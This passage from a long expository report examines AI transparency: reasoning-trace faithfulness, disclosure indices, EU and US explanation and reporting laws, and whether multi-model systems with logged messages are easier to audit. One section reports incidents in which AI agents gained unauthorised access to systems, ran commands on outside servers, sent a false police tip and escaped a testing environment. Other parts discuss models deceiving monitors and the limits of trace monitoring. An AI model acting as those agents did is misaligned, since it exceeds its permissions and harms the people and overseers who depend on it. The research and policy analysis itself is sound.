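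Most of these findings come from private tests that outsiders cannot repeat without the traces. OpenAI's disclosure about Astra drew heavy criticism, but the company released the model anyway, and Davies and Bearman take this as a sign that reputational damage may not be enough to preserve monitorability. They also describe a proposal by Greenblatt and colleagues that developers report the longest computation a model can perform without readable intermediate steps, and have outsiders verify the figure. A verified figure would have settled much of the argument over Astra's depth.

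A system card can give the owner a reason to distrust traces in general, but it cannot show whether the employment gap counted against applicant A, because it describes a model's average behaviour on the developer's tests.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Outside researchers also score companies on how much they disclose. The latest edition of Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, from December 2025, rates 13 companies on 100 indicators. Seven companies, including OpenAI and Google, submitted their own reports, and the index team wrote the reports for the other six, including Anthropic and DeepSeek.

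The average score on the index was 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024 but slightly above the 2023 average of 37. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025), written by the index's own researchers, says that xAI and Midjourney share no information about their training data, their models' risks or the steps they take to reduce those risks.

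Part of the fall comes from changes in the index. The researchers added new indicators and made several old ones stricter, and they scored four companies for the first time, xAI and Midjourney among them. Without those two, the average would be

(13 × 40 − 2 × 14) / 11 ≈ 45

That is still well below 58, but nobody can tell from the published averages how much of the remaining difference is due to the stricter criteria. The edition is also out of date for anyone choosing a product now, because it scored OpenAI on o3, Anthropic on Claude 4 and Google on Gemini 2.5.

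*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found that a company's transparency depends mainly on how much that company cares about it, because the industry has no common incentive. It suggests that the large frontier developers, which scored in the middle, disclose enough to avoid embarrassment and have little reason to disclose more. If that is right, only legal duties are likely to make them disclose much more.

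### Legal rights to an explanation

The strongest rights come from European law, which gives them to the applicants rather than the owner. Suppose the firm is in Vienna and rejects applicant A because the model ranked B first.

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a person subject to a fully automated decision with serious effects can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice of the European Union explained what this means in case C-203/22, decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court held that she was entitled to a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data.

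The Court added that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because an ordinary person could not understand either. It might be enough to tell her to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result. If the company believes the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the secret against the person's right.

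The owner can produce something surprisingly close to this with a chat window. The owner could tell applicant A how often A came first in 50 runs with the employment gap and in 50 runs without it. A printout of the network's activations would be useless for this purpose, and a fluent paragraph about professional standards would fail if it did not describe what had happened. Because of the words "actually applied", this ruling is the closest current law comes to requiring faithful explanations. But the Court did not specify how to verify an explanation of a large neural network, and it did not require the trace.

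The right does not apply if the owner reads both CVs and decides independently, because the decision is then not fully automated. But in an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that a score itself counts as an automated decision when the company receiving it draws strongly on it. An owner who always follows the model's ranking would probably fall under that rule.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers more decisions but entitles people to less. It applies to decisions based on the output of a high-risk AI system, even if a person makes the final choice. The Act lists evaluating job candidates as a high-risk use. The affected person can ask the organisation that used the system for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The owner could comply by telling applicant A that a language model ranked the candidates,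 that the owner followed the ranking, and that the certificate was decisive. The article does not entitle A to an account of what the network computed.

Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, until 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, so lawyers could argue about whether its date has moved too. But it covers only systems that the Act classifies as high-risk, so applicant A would be unwise to rely on it before December 2027.

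### Duties to regulators and the public

Other rules require developers to disclose information about their models, mostly to governments. Companies that have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, including OpenAI, must send a Model Report to the European Commission's AI Office by the time they put a model on the market. TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) explains that the report covers the company's evaluations, its safety measures and any findings by outside evaluators. It must also include five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that someone outside the company can assess the work.

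Users do not receive these reports. The code calls for a shortened public version only where one is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and companies may remove sensitive commercial information from it.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that describes how they manage catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report with the model's intended uses, a summary of their risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They may redact trade secrets but must describe what kind of information they removed and why. Reports of critical safety incidents go to the state's Office of Emergency Services instead of the public.

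SB 53 requires developers to report one type of incident that directly involves reasoning, in which a model uses deception to get around their controls or monitoring. The requirement applies if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. The law also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A developer might break this rule by knowingly exaggerating how well it could monitor a dangerous model. The rule would not cover a model that gave the owner a false reason for a ranking.

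From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours.

| Rule | Who gets the information | What they get |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, after C-203/22 | The person affected | How the decision-maker actually used their data |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The person affected | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |
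| EU code of practice | The AI Office | Evaluations, safety measures and samples of outputs |
| SB 53 | The public, and the state for incidents | Risk framework and a report on each new frontier model |
| RAISE Act | The public, and the state for incidents | Risk framework |

None of these rules entitles anyone to a reasoning trace or requires a developer to show that a trace or summary is faithful. The GDPR comes closest, but it places the duty to explain on the owner of the firm, who knows less about the model than anyone else involved except the applicants. The owner has no matching right to get the explanation from the developer.

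### Does accountability need readable reasoning?

*Suspicious Minds* (Winter and O'Keefe, 2026) argues that AI systems nobody can monitor undermine accountability, and that developers should not make systems more capable if doing so makes them harder to scrutinise. The essay opens with a list of incidents from 2026. OpenAI's agents spent several days gaining unauthorised access to systems at Hugging Face and at OpenAI itself. Anthropic's agents ran commands on outside servers and sent a false tip to a real police department. Google's Gemini broke out of another company's testing environment and hacked several firms.

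The Hugging Face case supports the argument. Investigators relied on the agents' traces, and OpenAI has said its trace monitoring would probably have caught the activity if it had been running. Without the traces, records of commands and network traffic would still show what an agent did, but they would be much weaker evidence of whether it had misunderstood its instructions or planned to get around them. Developers need to know which of these happened in order to fix the problem.

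The usual reasons for withholding traces do not answer Winter's argument. OpenAI or an outside investigator can read a trace that OpenAI hides from its customers, but reasoning that takes place only in a network's activations may be unreadable to everyone. Someone could accept every reason for hiding traces from the public and still agree that developers should not build models whose reasoning nobody can follow. OpenAI's argument from monitoring even depends on a similar concern, since OpenAI defends secrecy as a way to keep traces informative.

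Those reasons are also weaker when a particular person has a complaint. Distillation takes many traces, so one page about two bookkeepers would be almost useless to a rival. Dangerous content is a reason to have an official read the page first. The procedure in C-203/22, in which an authority or court sees the secret and weighs the competing interests, could handle both concerns. Davies and Bearman propose something similar for safety research, with access for governments, accredited researchers and other qualified outsiders.

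However, reading the trace may not help applicant A much. Traces often omit simple influences such as a career gap, so a judge who read a page of sensible reasoning about certificates might wrongly conclude that the gap played no part. Readable reasoning matters most for long operations that require planning, like the attack on Hugging Face. For a ranking of two CVs, running the model repeatedly with and without the gap would be better evidence than the trace, but this requires the same version of the model, and none of the rules above obliges the developer to keep it available until A complains.

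## The case for building AI from many inspectable parts, and the case against

A developer could make a hiring tool less dependent on reasoning traces by building it as a multi-model system, so that part of the work takes place in recorded messages. Researchers have proposed several systems like this. Most of the proposals had other main aims, such as safety or lower costs, and their claims about transparency range from modest to very strong.

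### What the proposals claim

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, argued against the assumption that highly capable AI will be a single agent with goals of its own. His alternative, comprehensive AI services, is a large collection of systems that each perform a bounded task, such as developing new systems. He writes that deep learning is opaque and may remain so, but that developers can still control the information each system receives and monitor what passes between systems.

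Drexler returned to the idea in *The Open Agency Model*, after large language models had appeared. In this version, some models propose plans, others criticise them, and separate agents carry out the chosen plan in small steps. The planning models have to write their plans out because other agents will act on them. In a footnote, Drexler adds that people may be able to interpret the plans too, "with caveats".

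In *Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles*, Friston, Ramstead and colleagues (2022), most of whom worked at the AI company VERSES, propose a network of agents that each have an explicit probabilistic model of the world. The agents send each other probabilities, so every message includes a measure of uncertainty. People could query such a model and examine its inferences "forensically". In *Designing explainable artificial intelligence with active inference*, Albarracin, Hipólito and colleagues (2023), also largely from VERSES, add that the model's factors have explicit labels, so a person can read each factor's contribution directly from the model's structure.

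A small invented model shows what they mean. Suppose every applicant starts with even odds of being suitable, and each fact multiplies those odds by a fixed number. Applicant A's long experience counts for 2.4, the employment gap for 0.9 and the missing certificate for 0.5:

odds for A = 1 × 2.4 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 1.08

Odds of 1.08 to 1 give a probability of 1.08 / 2.08, or 52%. Anyone can see that the gap reduced A's odds by a tenth, and that ignoring it would raise the probability to 55%. No method for interpreting a large network gives such a clear answer.

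However, someone has to choose the factors that matter and turn two CVs into values for them, which today probably means using a language model. Exact calculation with 30 hidden yes-or-no factors that all interact can also require summing over more than a billion (2³⁰) combinations. Friston and colleagues acknowledge this computational burden and suggest approximations. Both papers describe designs and do not test whether people understand the resulting systems better.

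Compound AI systems, which combine models with tools such as search engines and databases, are already common, and the usual argument for them is practical. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), a position paper from Nvidia's research arm, points out that AI agents mostly repeat a few narrow tasks. A model small enough for a consumer device can handle many of these. Serving a model with 7 billion weights costs 10–30 times less than serving one with 70–175 billion. The paper mentions transparency only as a side benefit, describing systems of small parts as "faster to debug". It also suggests logging the calls between parts, but to collect training data for the next small model.

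In the Google DeepMind paper *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) suggest that general intelligence might first arise in a network of agents that each lack it. In their example, one agent finds a company's filings, another extracts revenue and income, a third analyses the trend, and a coordinator writes the report. They treat this mainly as a danger, since people might not notice when such a network became generally capable. But they also see an advantage for regulators, who would deal with "a transparent, external system of interactions" instead of an opaque process inside one model.

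### The two bookkeepers in a multi-model system

Suppose a developer builds the hiring tool from parts, and the owner writes down the criteria before seeing any CVs. The tool works as follows:

1. A small model reads each CV and fills in a form with the length of each bookkeeping job, any certificates and a list of duties. The form has no space for names, dates or contact details.
2. An ordinary program awards points for experience and certificates. A larger language model awards points for how well the duties match the job advertisement. Both receive only the form.
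3. A small model from a different developer compares each entry on the form with the CV, and a program recalculates the totals.
4. Software compiles a report for the owner and stores every message, with the version of the part that produced it.

The table shows an invented result.

| Criterion | Awarded by | Applicant A | Applicant B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One point for every two full years of experience, up to four | Program | 4 | 2 |
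| Three points for a certificate | Program | 0 | 3 |
| Up to five points for matching duties | Language model | 3 | 4 |
| Total | Program | 7 | 9 |

The owner can now work out that the certificate decided the result. Without it, B would have 6 points and A would win with 7. The owner can also see that the language model's scores could have changed the result. B led by 5 points to 4 before the model scored the duties, so A would have won if the model had given it at least two more points than B.

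The owner also knows that the parts that awarded points never received the names or the dates of the gap, so the names could affect the ranking only through what the first model wrote on the form. With the monolithic model, the owner could only estimate the names' effect from hundreds of runs.

The record does not show why B's duties earned 4 points and A's only 3.

### Where the answers come from

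Six mechanisms contribute to these answers, and a system can have some of them without the others.

**Recorded messages** are useful because they limit what the next part receives. A name in a monolithic model's prompt can affect the answer without appearing in the trace, but the scoring model in the hiring tool receives only the form, which omits the name. Drexler's general rule is that a part cannot pass on information it does not have, however the parts encode their messages. But a part may infer what it was not given. If the list of duties mentions bookkeeping for a women's football club, the scoring model may guess the applicant's sex.

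**Records of what each part did** let the owner trace a mistake to its source. If the report lists seven years of experience for A instead of eleven, the owner can look for the first message that contains the wrong number. *A Reference Architecture for Designing Foundation Model Based Systems* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) recommends recording the inputs and outputs of every model, filter and outside tool, because several companies may share responsibility for a decision.

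Tomašev and colleagues suggest storing such records in a log that people can add to but not edit. Each entry includes a short code calculated from the previous entry, so if someone later changes an entry, the codes no longer match. This would stop the firm from quietly rewriting the record after A complains, but it cannot show that the entries were accurate when written.

A record of which services a system used can be informative even if nobody can read the system's internal plans. In Drexler's example, a system that organises food production would normally use services for preparing and delivering food. If it also used one for synthesising neurotoxins, that could trigger a warning.

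**Testing against a specification** works best for narrow parts. Every CV has a correct length of employment, so the developer can run the extracting model on 1,000 CVs with known answers and publish its error rate. There is no equivalent answer key for "the better applicant". The developer can also change the name on a CV and compare the two resulting forms line by line. Drexler adds that testing a part separately gives clearer results than testing the same function inside an agent that may have an incentive to deceive.

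**Replacing one part at a time** shows what that part contributed. The owner could keep the saved forms and run them through a different scoring model. If B's points for duties fell from 4 to 2, the applicants would tie at 7, and the owner would know the scoring model caused the change. In a monolithic model, retraining the network to fix how it treats employment gaps could also change how it handles other tasks.

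Comparing the outputs of independently built models helps people find doubtful entries. If one developer's model finds eleven years of experience on a CV and another developer's model finds nine, a person can check the CV for the correct number.

**Checkers that verify an answer** can confirm that it is right without showing how it was found. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 391 takes some work, but anyone can confirm that 17 × 23 is correct. Similarly, the program that recalculates the applicants' totals makes the totals trustworthy without adding to the owner's understanding. It cannot check the points for duties. Lu and colleagues note that a person or another model could review such judgments, though this would cost more.

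### Opaque parts and misleading messages

The most obvious objection is that each part may be as opaque as a monolithic model. Drexler accepts this, but his reply depends partly on the parts being narrow. He expects each part to reliably lack abilities far from its task, such as theorem proving in a vision system. That was a reasonable assumption for many systems in 2019, but it does not hold for a general language model in a narrow role, and Drexler's later proposal explicitly allows large models in every role. The scoring model in the hiring tool could probably prove theorems. More importantly, it could guess an applicant's age from a mention of outdated accounting software. A test on 1,000 forms would cover its assigned task, but not everything it might infer from the next form.

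Drexler also argues that a system trained with access to an efficient outside resource will not develop the same ability itself, so people can see when it uses the resource. This might work for a system that has the resource from the start. But Claude 3.5 Haiku had already learned to add inside its own layers, and connecting it to a calculator would not guarantee that it used it.

The messages can also mislead. Suppose the names on the CVs lead the extracting model to write that A "kept" accounts and B "managed" them. Both descriptions could be true, and the scoring model might reward the stronger verb. The names would then affect the ranking even though the form contains no names and no false statements. A form with only numbers and yes-or-no entries would make this less likely, but it would lose details that help distinguish good applicants. If the scoring model adds a written reason for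 its 4 points, that reason is as uncertain as any other explanation a model gives of its own output.

Training could make the messages harder to understand. Friston and colleagues observe that AI systems trained to write prompts for language models often produce unintelligible strings. If a developer trained the extracting and scoring models together and rewarded only the final ranking, their messages might become unintelligible too. Drexler says reviewers can reject poorly explained plans. Doing the same with messages would help keep them legible, but a clear message can still be unfaithful.

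Even so, the form is still more reliable than a reasoning trace. It is the only information from the CV that the scoring model received, so the owner can change one entry, run the model again and see whether the points change. With a monolithic model, the owner could edit the trace this way only if the developer allowed it, and the CV would still be in the prompt, where it could still affect the score.

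### When the whole differs from its parts

A system can also behave in a way that no test of a single part would reveal. Suppose the extracting model rounds each job down to whole years, and the program adds up the results. An applicant who worked two and a half years, took a break, and worked another three and a half has six years of experience, but the form lists two years and three years, which earns 2 points. Someone with six years in one job earns 3. Both parts meet their specifications, but together they penalise career breaks and changes of employer.

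Tomašev and colleagues warn that groups of agents may behave in harmful ways that nobody could predict from the agents' individual properties. They cite economic research in which pricing algorithms learned to keep prices high without communicating. A log of messages would contain no agreement, although a record of the prices might still show the pattern.

The number of possible interactions also grows faster than the number of parts. Five parts form 10 pairs, and 50 form 1,225. Lu and colleagues accept that splitting a system into smaller components can make it harder to understand how they work together, even if each is easier to change.

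Drexler says that unintended behaviour from connected services needs further study, but he expects it to be easier to handle than a single agent that modifies itself, because developers can learn which arrangements cause trouble and avoid them. The rounding example gives him some support, since a test of the whole system with made-up careers would expose the missing point, and the saved forms would show where it was lost. That advantage shrinks in a large network. Tomašev and colleagues expect agents to interact far too often for people to keep up, so other AI systems, which could be as opaque as the agents, would have to do much of the monitoring.

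#### Checks that share the same mistakes

Cross-checking depends on the models making different mistakes. Suppose two models each miss 10% of errors on the forms. If their misses are independent, both will miss the same error only 1% of the time. More generally, if p is the rate at which each model misses errors and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the rate at which both fail is

p² + ρ · p(1 − p)

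With a correlation of 0.5, the rate at which both models err is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09, or 5.5%. If the second model is an exact copy that always makes the same mistakes, the rate is 10%, and the second check adds nothing.

Drexler considers diversity among models essential for independent checks, while Tomašev and colleagues list it as an advantage that agents may be copies of one base model, because copies can coordinate more easily and are less likely to have conflicting aims. Both can be right, but a developer who chooses copies because they cooperate well loses much of the value of having them check each other. Choosing models from different companies helps only partly, since they may have learned from much of the same text.

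A commenter on *The Open Agency Model* proposes asking 10–20 models and comparing their plans, on the theory that rational agents should reach nearly the same answer. This would catch a single faulty model but not a prejudice that all of them had learned, and their agreement might make the owner trust the ranking more.

### The case for one large model

The main argument for a single network is performance. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* presents the case against its own position, which is that large models tend to do better at language tasks than small models of the same generation, even those trained specifically for the tasks. Lu and colleagues add that one very large model may benefit from training on text, images and other data together. A large network can also connect details across a whole CV, such as a change of job and a certificate, as a human reader can.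 The form in the hiring tool may discard that connection.

Whether a system of many parts costs less to run than one large model depends on its design. If a large model costs 10–30 times as much per call as a small one, six calls to a small model cost 20–60% as much as one call to a large model. The hiring tool, however, makes four small calls and two large ones, so it costs about 2.1–2.4 times as much as a single large call. The commenter who proposed comparing 10–20 models expects hardware to cost about 10–20 times as much, but thinks the expense is worthwhile when users are accountable for the consequences. Developers must also design, test and maintain every connection between the parts. In 2019, Drexler raised high development costs as an objection to his model and replied that engineers already build complex products by combining components.

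Tomašev and colleagues expect the economics to favour specialists, because a frontier model costs too much for most tasks. That is a stronger argument for cheap models than for readable systems. If one cheap general model could do the whole ranking well enough, the developer would have no financial reason to divide the work.

Parts may also disappear as models improve. Lu and colleagues expect large models to absorb many of the components around them, citing Tesla's work on a single model that turns sensor data into driving decisions. CSET's *AI System to Model Innovation*, from a policy research centre at Georgetown University, likewise treats advances in compound systems as an early sign of what frontier models will later do. If a new model could extract the facts and score them in one call, the developer would save money by removing the form, but the owner would lose the record. A developer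 who wanted to keep the record would have to make it a separate requirement.

A single reasoning model's trace can read like a group discussion, with a proposed answer in one passage, an objection in another and an arithmetic check in a third. This may well improve the answer, and one could argue that it provides much of what a group would. But the same weights produce every passage, with access to the whole prompt, including the names. The developer cannot test the source of the objections separately or replace it with a model from another company. The apparent debate may not affect the outcome either, since Boppana and colleagues found that a trace can keep comparing options after the answer is settled. A system made from several copies of one model has some of the same weaknesses, but its developer can at least withhold the names from the copy that awards the points.

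Many designs fall between these extremes. The survey *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025) recommends small models for most steps and large ones for the hardest, including safety-critical judgments. That makes economic sense, and the log would show which model handled each case. In the hiring tool, small models would read the CVs, but a close decision between two good bookkeepers would go to the large model, whose reasoning is the hardest to inspect.

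The owner may not be able to see the log anyway. Lu and colleagues point out that some providers may treat the intermediate steps as confidential business information. A company that sells the hiring tool could keep a record of every form and score but show the owner only that B came first.

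## Tests of multi-model systems: are they easier to understand?

The scoring model in the hiring tool receives only a form, so applicants' names cannot reach it directly. Researchers at Anthropic tested this kind of separation in 2023 on an early Claude model. Later experiments have focused more on the message log and whether anyone can use it to find out what went wrong.

### Answering sub-questions separately

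Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, had a model answer 1,200 multiple-choice questions in several ways. One question was whether the band The Shins formed before Paramore. With an ordinary reasoning trace, the model wrote out its steps and then chose an answer.

With factored decomposition, the model wrote sub-questions, and software sent each one to the model in a new conversation that did not contain the original question. The model answered 1996 for The Shins in one conversation and 2004 for Paramore in another. In a final call, it received the original question with both dates and chose the answer. In an intermediate version, the model wrote sub-questions but answered them all in one conversation.

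| | Ordinary trace | Sub-questions, one conversation | Sub-questions, separate conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Answers that changed after a planted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Accuracy lost when the user suggested a wrong answer | 21.3 points | 29.1 points | 9.2 points |

The last row is the best evidence for separation. In that test, the user's message included a wrong guess at the answer, and the researchers never saw the model mention the guess in its reasoning. Using sub-questions without separate conversations made the model more suggestible. Answering them in separate conversations helped, presumably because those calls did not receive the guess. The remaining loss of 9.2 points probably came from the calls that wrote the sub-questions and combined the answers, which still received the whole message. The extracting model in the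 hiring tool is similarly exposed to bias because it reads the names.

Another bias, making A the correct answer to every worked example in the prompt, changed accuracy by less than 3 points under all three methods.

Planted mistakes changed the answer more often under both kinds of decomposition, so the answers depended more on the written steps. Readers can therefore learn more from the steps, but an error in them is also more likely to make the answer wrong. Using separate conversations lowered accuracy by 4.2 percentage points, or about 50 extra wrong answers in 1,200. Some sub-questions made no sense without the original question, and the model sometimes asked them again without getting a useful reply.

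The experiment used copies of one model, so the benefit came from limiting what each call received and did not require different models. With a current reasoning model, the separation might reduce accuracy less, or it might help less, and a result from 2023 is not enough to tell which.

A stricter design replaces some of the model calls with ordinary software. In 2023, Lyu and colleagues proposed having a model translate a question into a program, which an interpreter then runs to compute the answer. The program is a faithful account of how the answer was computed, because running it produces the answer, but it does not explain why the model wrote that program.

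Showing readers the intermediate messages can help even without such a guarantee. Chen, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *MoA is All You Need*, describe a system of small models at the investment company Vanguard and claim it has built-in transparency. They do not test whether readers understand it better, but one of their examples shows how the messages could help. Two models answered a question about Apple's outlook, each using a different company document, and a third call combined their answers. One model had given the expected gross margin as 44–44.5%. The combined answer left this out, although the researchers gave that answer full marks for completeness. A reader can spot the omission by comparing the combined answer with the two earlier ones.

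### Finding the step that went wrong

If a log makes a system understandable, someone with the log should be able to identify which part caused a failure. Researchers call this task failure attribution, and they have mostly tested language models on it.

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, studied seven multi-agent systems, which failed on 41–86.7% of their tasks. They sorted the failures into 14 types, some of which arise between agents, such as when one ignores another's input or does not ask for clarification. They note that multi-agent systems often perform little better than a single agent on popular benchmarks.

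The Who&When benchmark, also from 2025, tests whether methods can find where in a log a failure happened, beyond identifying its type. According to *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026), it has 184 logs of failed runs, 126 from systems assembled by an algorithm and 58 from Magentic-One, a system designed by people. Human experts agreed on the responsible agent and the decisive step in each log. The first methods found the step in only 25.5% of cases on one part of the benchmark and 8.8% on the other, according to *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026).

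Results have since improved. In *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Bakish, Dudai and colleagues (2026) used one model to turn the log into a diagram showing which earlier outputs each later step reused. A second model then worked backwards through the diagram, checking each link against the log. The table compares their method with a plain reading of the log and with the method from *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs*, which also builds a graph. None of the models was given the right answer to the original task.

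| Method and model | Assembled systems: agent | Assembled systems: step | Magentic-One: agent | Magentic-One: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain log, Claude Opus 5 | 67.2% | 46.4% | 50.0% | 22.4% |
| *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs*, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.8% | 45.6% | 72.4% | 29.3% |
| Bakish and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 | 71.2% | 55.2% | 63.8% | 29.3% |

Close comparisons are unreliable because the samples are small. The 29.3% is 17 of 58 logs, and the record of 55.2% is only about four logs better than the previous best. On the assembled systems, the method of Bakish and colleagues came within three steps of the correct step 84% of the time, which would save an engineer a lot of reading. But on Magentic-One, it missed the exact step in more than two-thirds of cases.

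The layout of the log also matters. When Bakish and colleagues grouped consecutive steps by the same agent, without adding any information, Claude Sonnet 4's step-level accuracy rose from 20.6% to 48.4%. Opus 5, a stronger model, gained only 2.4 points. A weaker reader may therefore learn very little from a log even if the developer recorded every message.

#### Recording what each part received

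Who&When's logs contain what each agent wrote but not the instructions and messages it received. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, judged that this kept developers from reliably assigning blame in at least 21% of Who&When's cases. They collected 220 failed runs with the agents' inputs, prompts and tool records. A model that could search these complete logs and knew the task's correct answer named the right agent in 66% of cases and the right step in 30%. Without the inputs and the description of the system, the figures fell to 54% and 17%.

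This supports having the hiring tool save the form as well as the scores, because a score that makes sense for one form can be absurd for another. But even with everything saved, the model missed the step in most cases.

One of the three systems in the same experiment, SWE-Agent, is a single agent with tools for repairing code, and the researchers treated its planning and tool-use modules as its parts. The diagnosing model found the right step in 29.6% of SWE-Agent's failures, compared with 30.6% and 30.8% for the two multi-agent systems. This is weak evidence because the tasks differed, but it gives no sign that dividing the work among several agents made mistakes easier to find.

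#### When a failure has no single cause

Some of these low scores may be due more to how the benchmarks pose the question than to the models. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which three experts read 289 logs and marked every step they thought had contributed to the failure. The experts differed in up to about 60% of cases. In one example, an analyst expects the agents to search the web first and blames the step that started with code, while another finds that step acceptable. When sampled several times, models found many of the experts' different answers. The paper concludes that benchmarks with one correct answer have understated the models' ability.

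Annotators agreed far more in *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), where at least two of three chose the same critical error in 98.2% of customer-service runs and 91.9% of much longer coding runs. These figures can include runs where the third annotator disagreed. The annotators also had to choose a single error, whereas the experts in the other study could mark any number of steps. Disagreement therefore depends partly on the instructions, but it probably also grows when a task has several reasonable approaches.

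To avoid relying on human judgment, Naagarajan and Streif replayed runs of a customer-service agent and looked for the first action after which the correct remaining actions could no longer reach the goal. Only 66 of 596 failures, or 11.1%, had such an action. In the others, the agent had stopped too early, so the researchers followed a convention and labelled the point where it stopped. A rule that always named the last step was right 67–96% of the time on their data, but its accuracy fell to near chance on the failures that replay could confirm.

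The hiring tool could fail in the same way. If no part of it checked whether B's certificate was still valid, no message in the log would contain the mistake, and the owner would have to notice that a message was missing.

#### Planted errors are easier to find

One way to be certain what caused a failure is to cause it deliberately. To build *Who&When Pro*, a benchmark of 12,326 failed runs, researchers replayed part of a successful run, planted an error and let the run continue. *ReCast* (2026) reports that they kept only the runs that the error caused to fail.

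However, the planted errors are often detectable from their wording alone. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, trained a simple word-based classifier that looked at each step without seeing the others. Given only the agent's written reasoning, it found every planted error in one system's runs and 95% in another's. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, read the whole log and found 58.8% in the first system.

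Xu and Gao also trained language models on the benchmark's labels from that first system. These models scored at least 99.7%, but they had learned to rely on a side effect of planting the error, after which the agent's written reasoning stopped. When the researchers filled in ordinary reasoning after that point, the trained models' scores fell by 31–99 points, while the scores of models without this training fell by at most 9.

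Detection rates for planted and natural errors differ in AFTraj, a benchmark that has both. A classifier given only the words of the current turn found 65.7% of the planted errors and 20.0% of the natural ones. GPT-4.1 found 48.1% of the planted errors and 54.5% of the natural ones. Scores on planted errors are therefore weak evidence of whether a company's log will help after a real failure.

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Harnesses Evolve, Which Models Should Follow?*, used only the multi-agent runs in *Who&When Pro* because they considered the single-agent runs nearly solved. On the multi-agent runs, a trained model with 9 billion weights beat the much larger Qwen3.8-Max by 4.4 points at naming the right agent. If single-agent logs are easier to diagnose, that counts against the claim that more parts make a system easier to follow. But some runs may also seem easy because they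 contain clues like those Xu and Gao found.

#### Failures that leave no trace in the log

*MAESTRO* (2026) reports that faulty multi-agent runs often finish without any error message, so someone reading the log may not notice the failure. It also reports that models asked to judge the same failures disagree about the cause.

Naagarajan and Streif measured how well different monitors separate failed customer-service runs from successful ones. Their score is the probability that a failed run looks more suspicious than a successful one, so 50% is chance. A language model that judged the transcripts scored 43%, no better than chance. A method that measured how far the agent's activations lay from those in successful runs scored 79%.

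The transcript was a poor guide to whether a run had succeeded, because success depended on the final contents of a database, and successful and failed runs could end with the same polite message. Comparing the text with that of successful runs also gave unstable results, scoring 81% when GPT-4o played the customer and 55% when an open-weight model did. The activations, which a message log leaves out, carried more information about failure here than the messages did, but the activation score fell to 62% on runs without any tool error.

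### Smaller models that write more

Proposals for multi-model systems often favour small models because they are cheap, and small models may also be easier to read. *Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI study by Guan, Wang and colleagues, measured how reliably a model could identify facts about another model's behaviour by reading that model's output. In one type of test, a mathematics problem can be solved in only a few ways, and the reading model has to find signs of one of them in the trace. One trace named the Chinese remainder theorem, while another seemed to use it but was too vague and confusing for a reader to be sure.

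The study's score is the share of real cases a reader identifies multiplied by the share of other cases it clears. Hase and Potts used the square root of this product. A reader that identified 80% of the real cases and cleared 95% of the others would score 0.76, compared with 0.25 for one that tossed a coin.

Longer traces generally scored higher. A developer could therefore replace a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons for longer, getting similar ability and giving readers more reasoning to examine. This takes extra computation. Computation per token grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights, so a model with 100 billion weights that writes 2,000 tokens uses about as much as one with 20 billion weights that writes 10,000. If the smaller model needs 15,000 tokens to reach the same answer, it uses about 50% more.

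Guan and colleagues also found that they could learn more from many models by asking follow-up questions and reading the new traces. But GPT-5 Thinking read the traces in most of these tests, and people may not benefit as much. In a study by Levy and colleagues, the 80 participants barely beat chance at finding which sentence had influenced a later one, and a longer trace gives people more sentences to search.

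The study compared single models, but a developer could apply the result to one part of a larger system. In the hiring tool, a smaller model could score the applicants' duties and write several pages about each form. This works only if a smaller model can do the job well enough. That is least likely for the hardest tasks, where people most want a frontier model.

### Do separately built models make separate mistakes?

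In 2025, Elliot Kim, Avi Garg, Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg compared the errors of more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They used two public leaderboards and a résumé-screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models that chose at random among three wrong options would agree a third of the time.

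Models from the same company, or with the same architecture, had more similar errors. Larger and more accurate models also had highly correlated errors even when their suppliers and architectures differed, so buying from different suppliers does not fully solve the problem. Goel and colleagues' *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also from 2025, similarly found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. It also found that a model acting as judge gives higher scores to models that resemble it.

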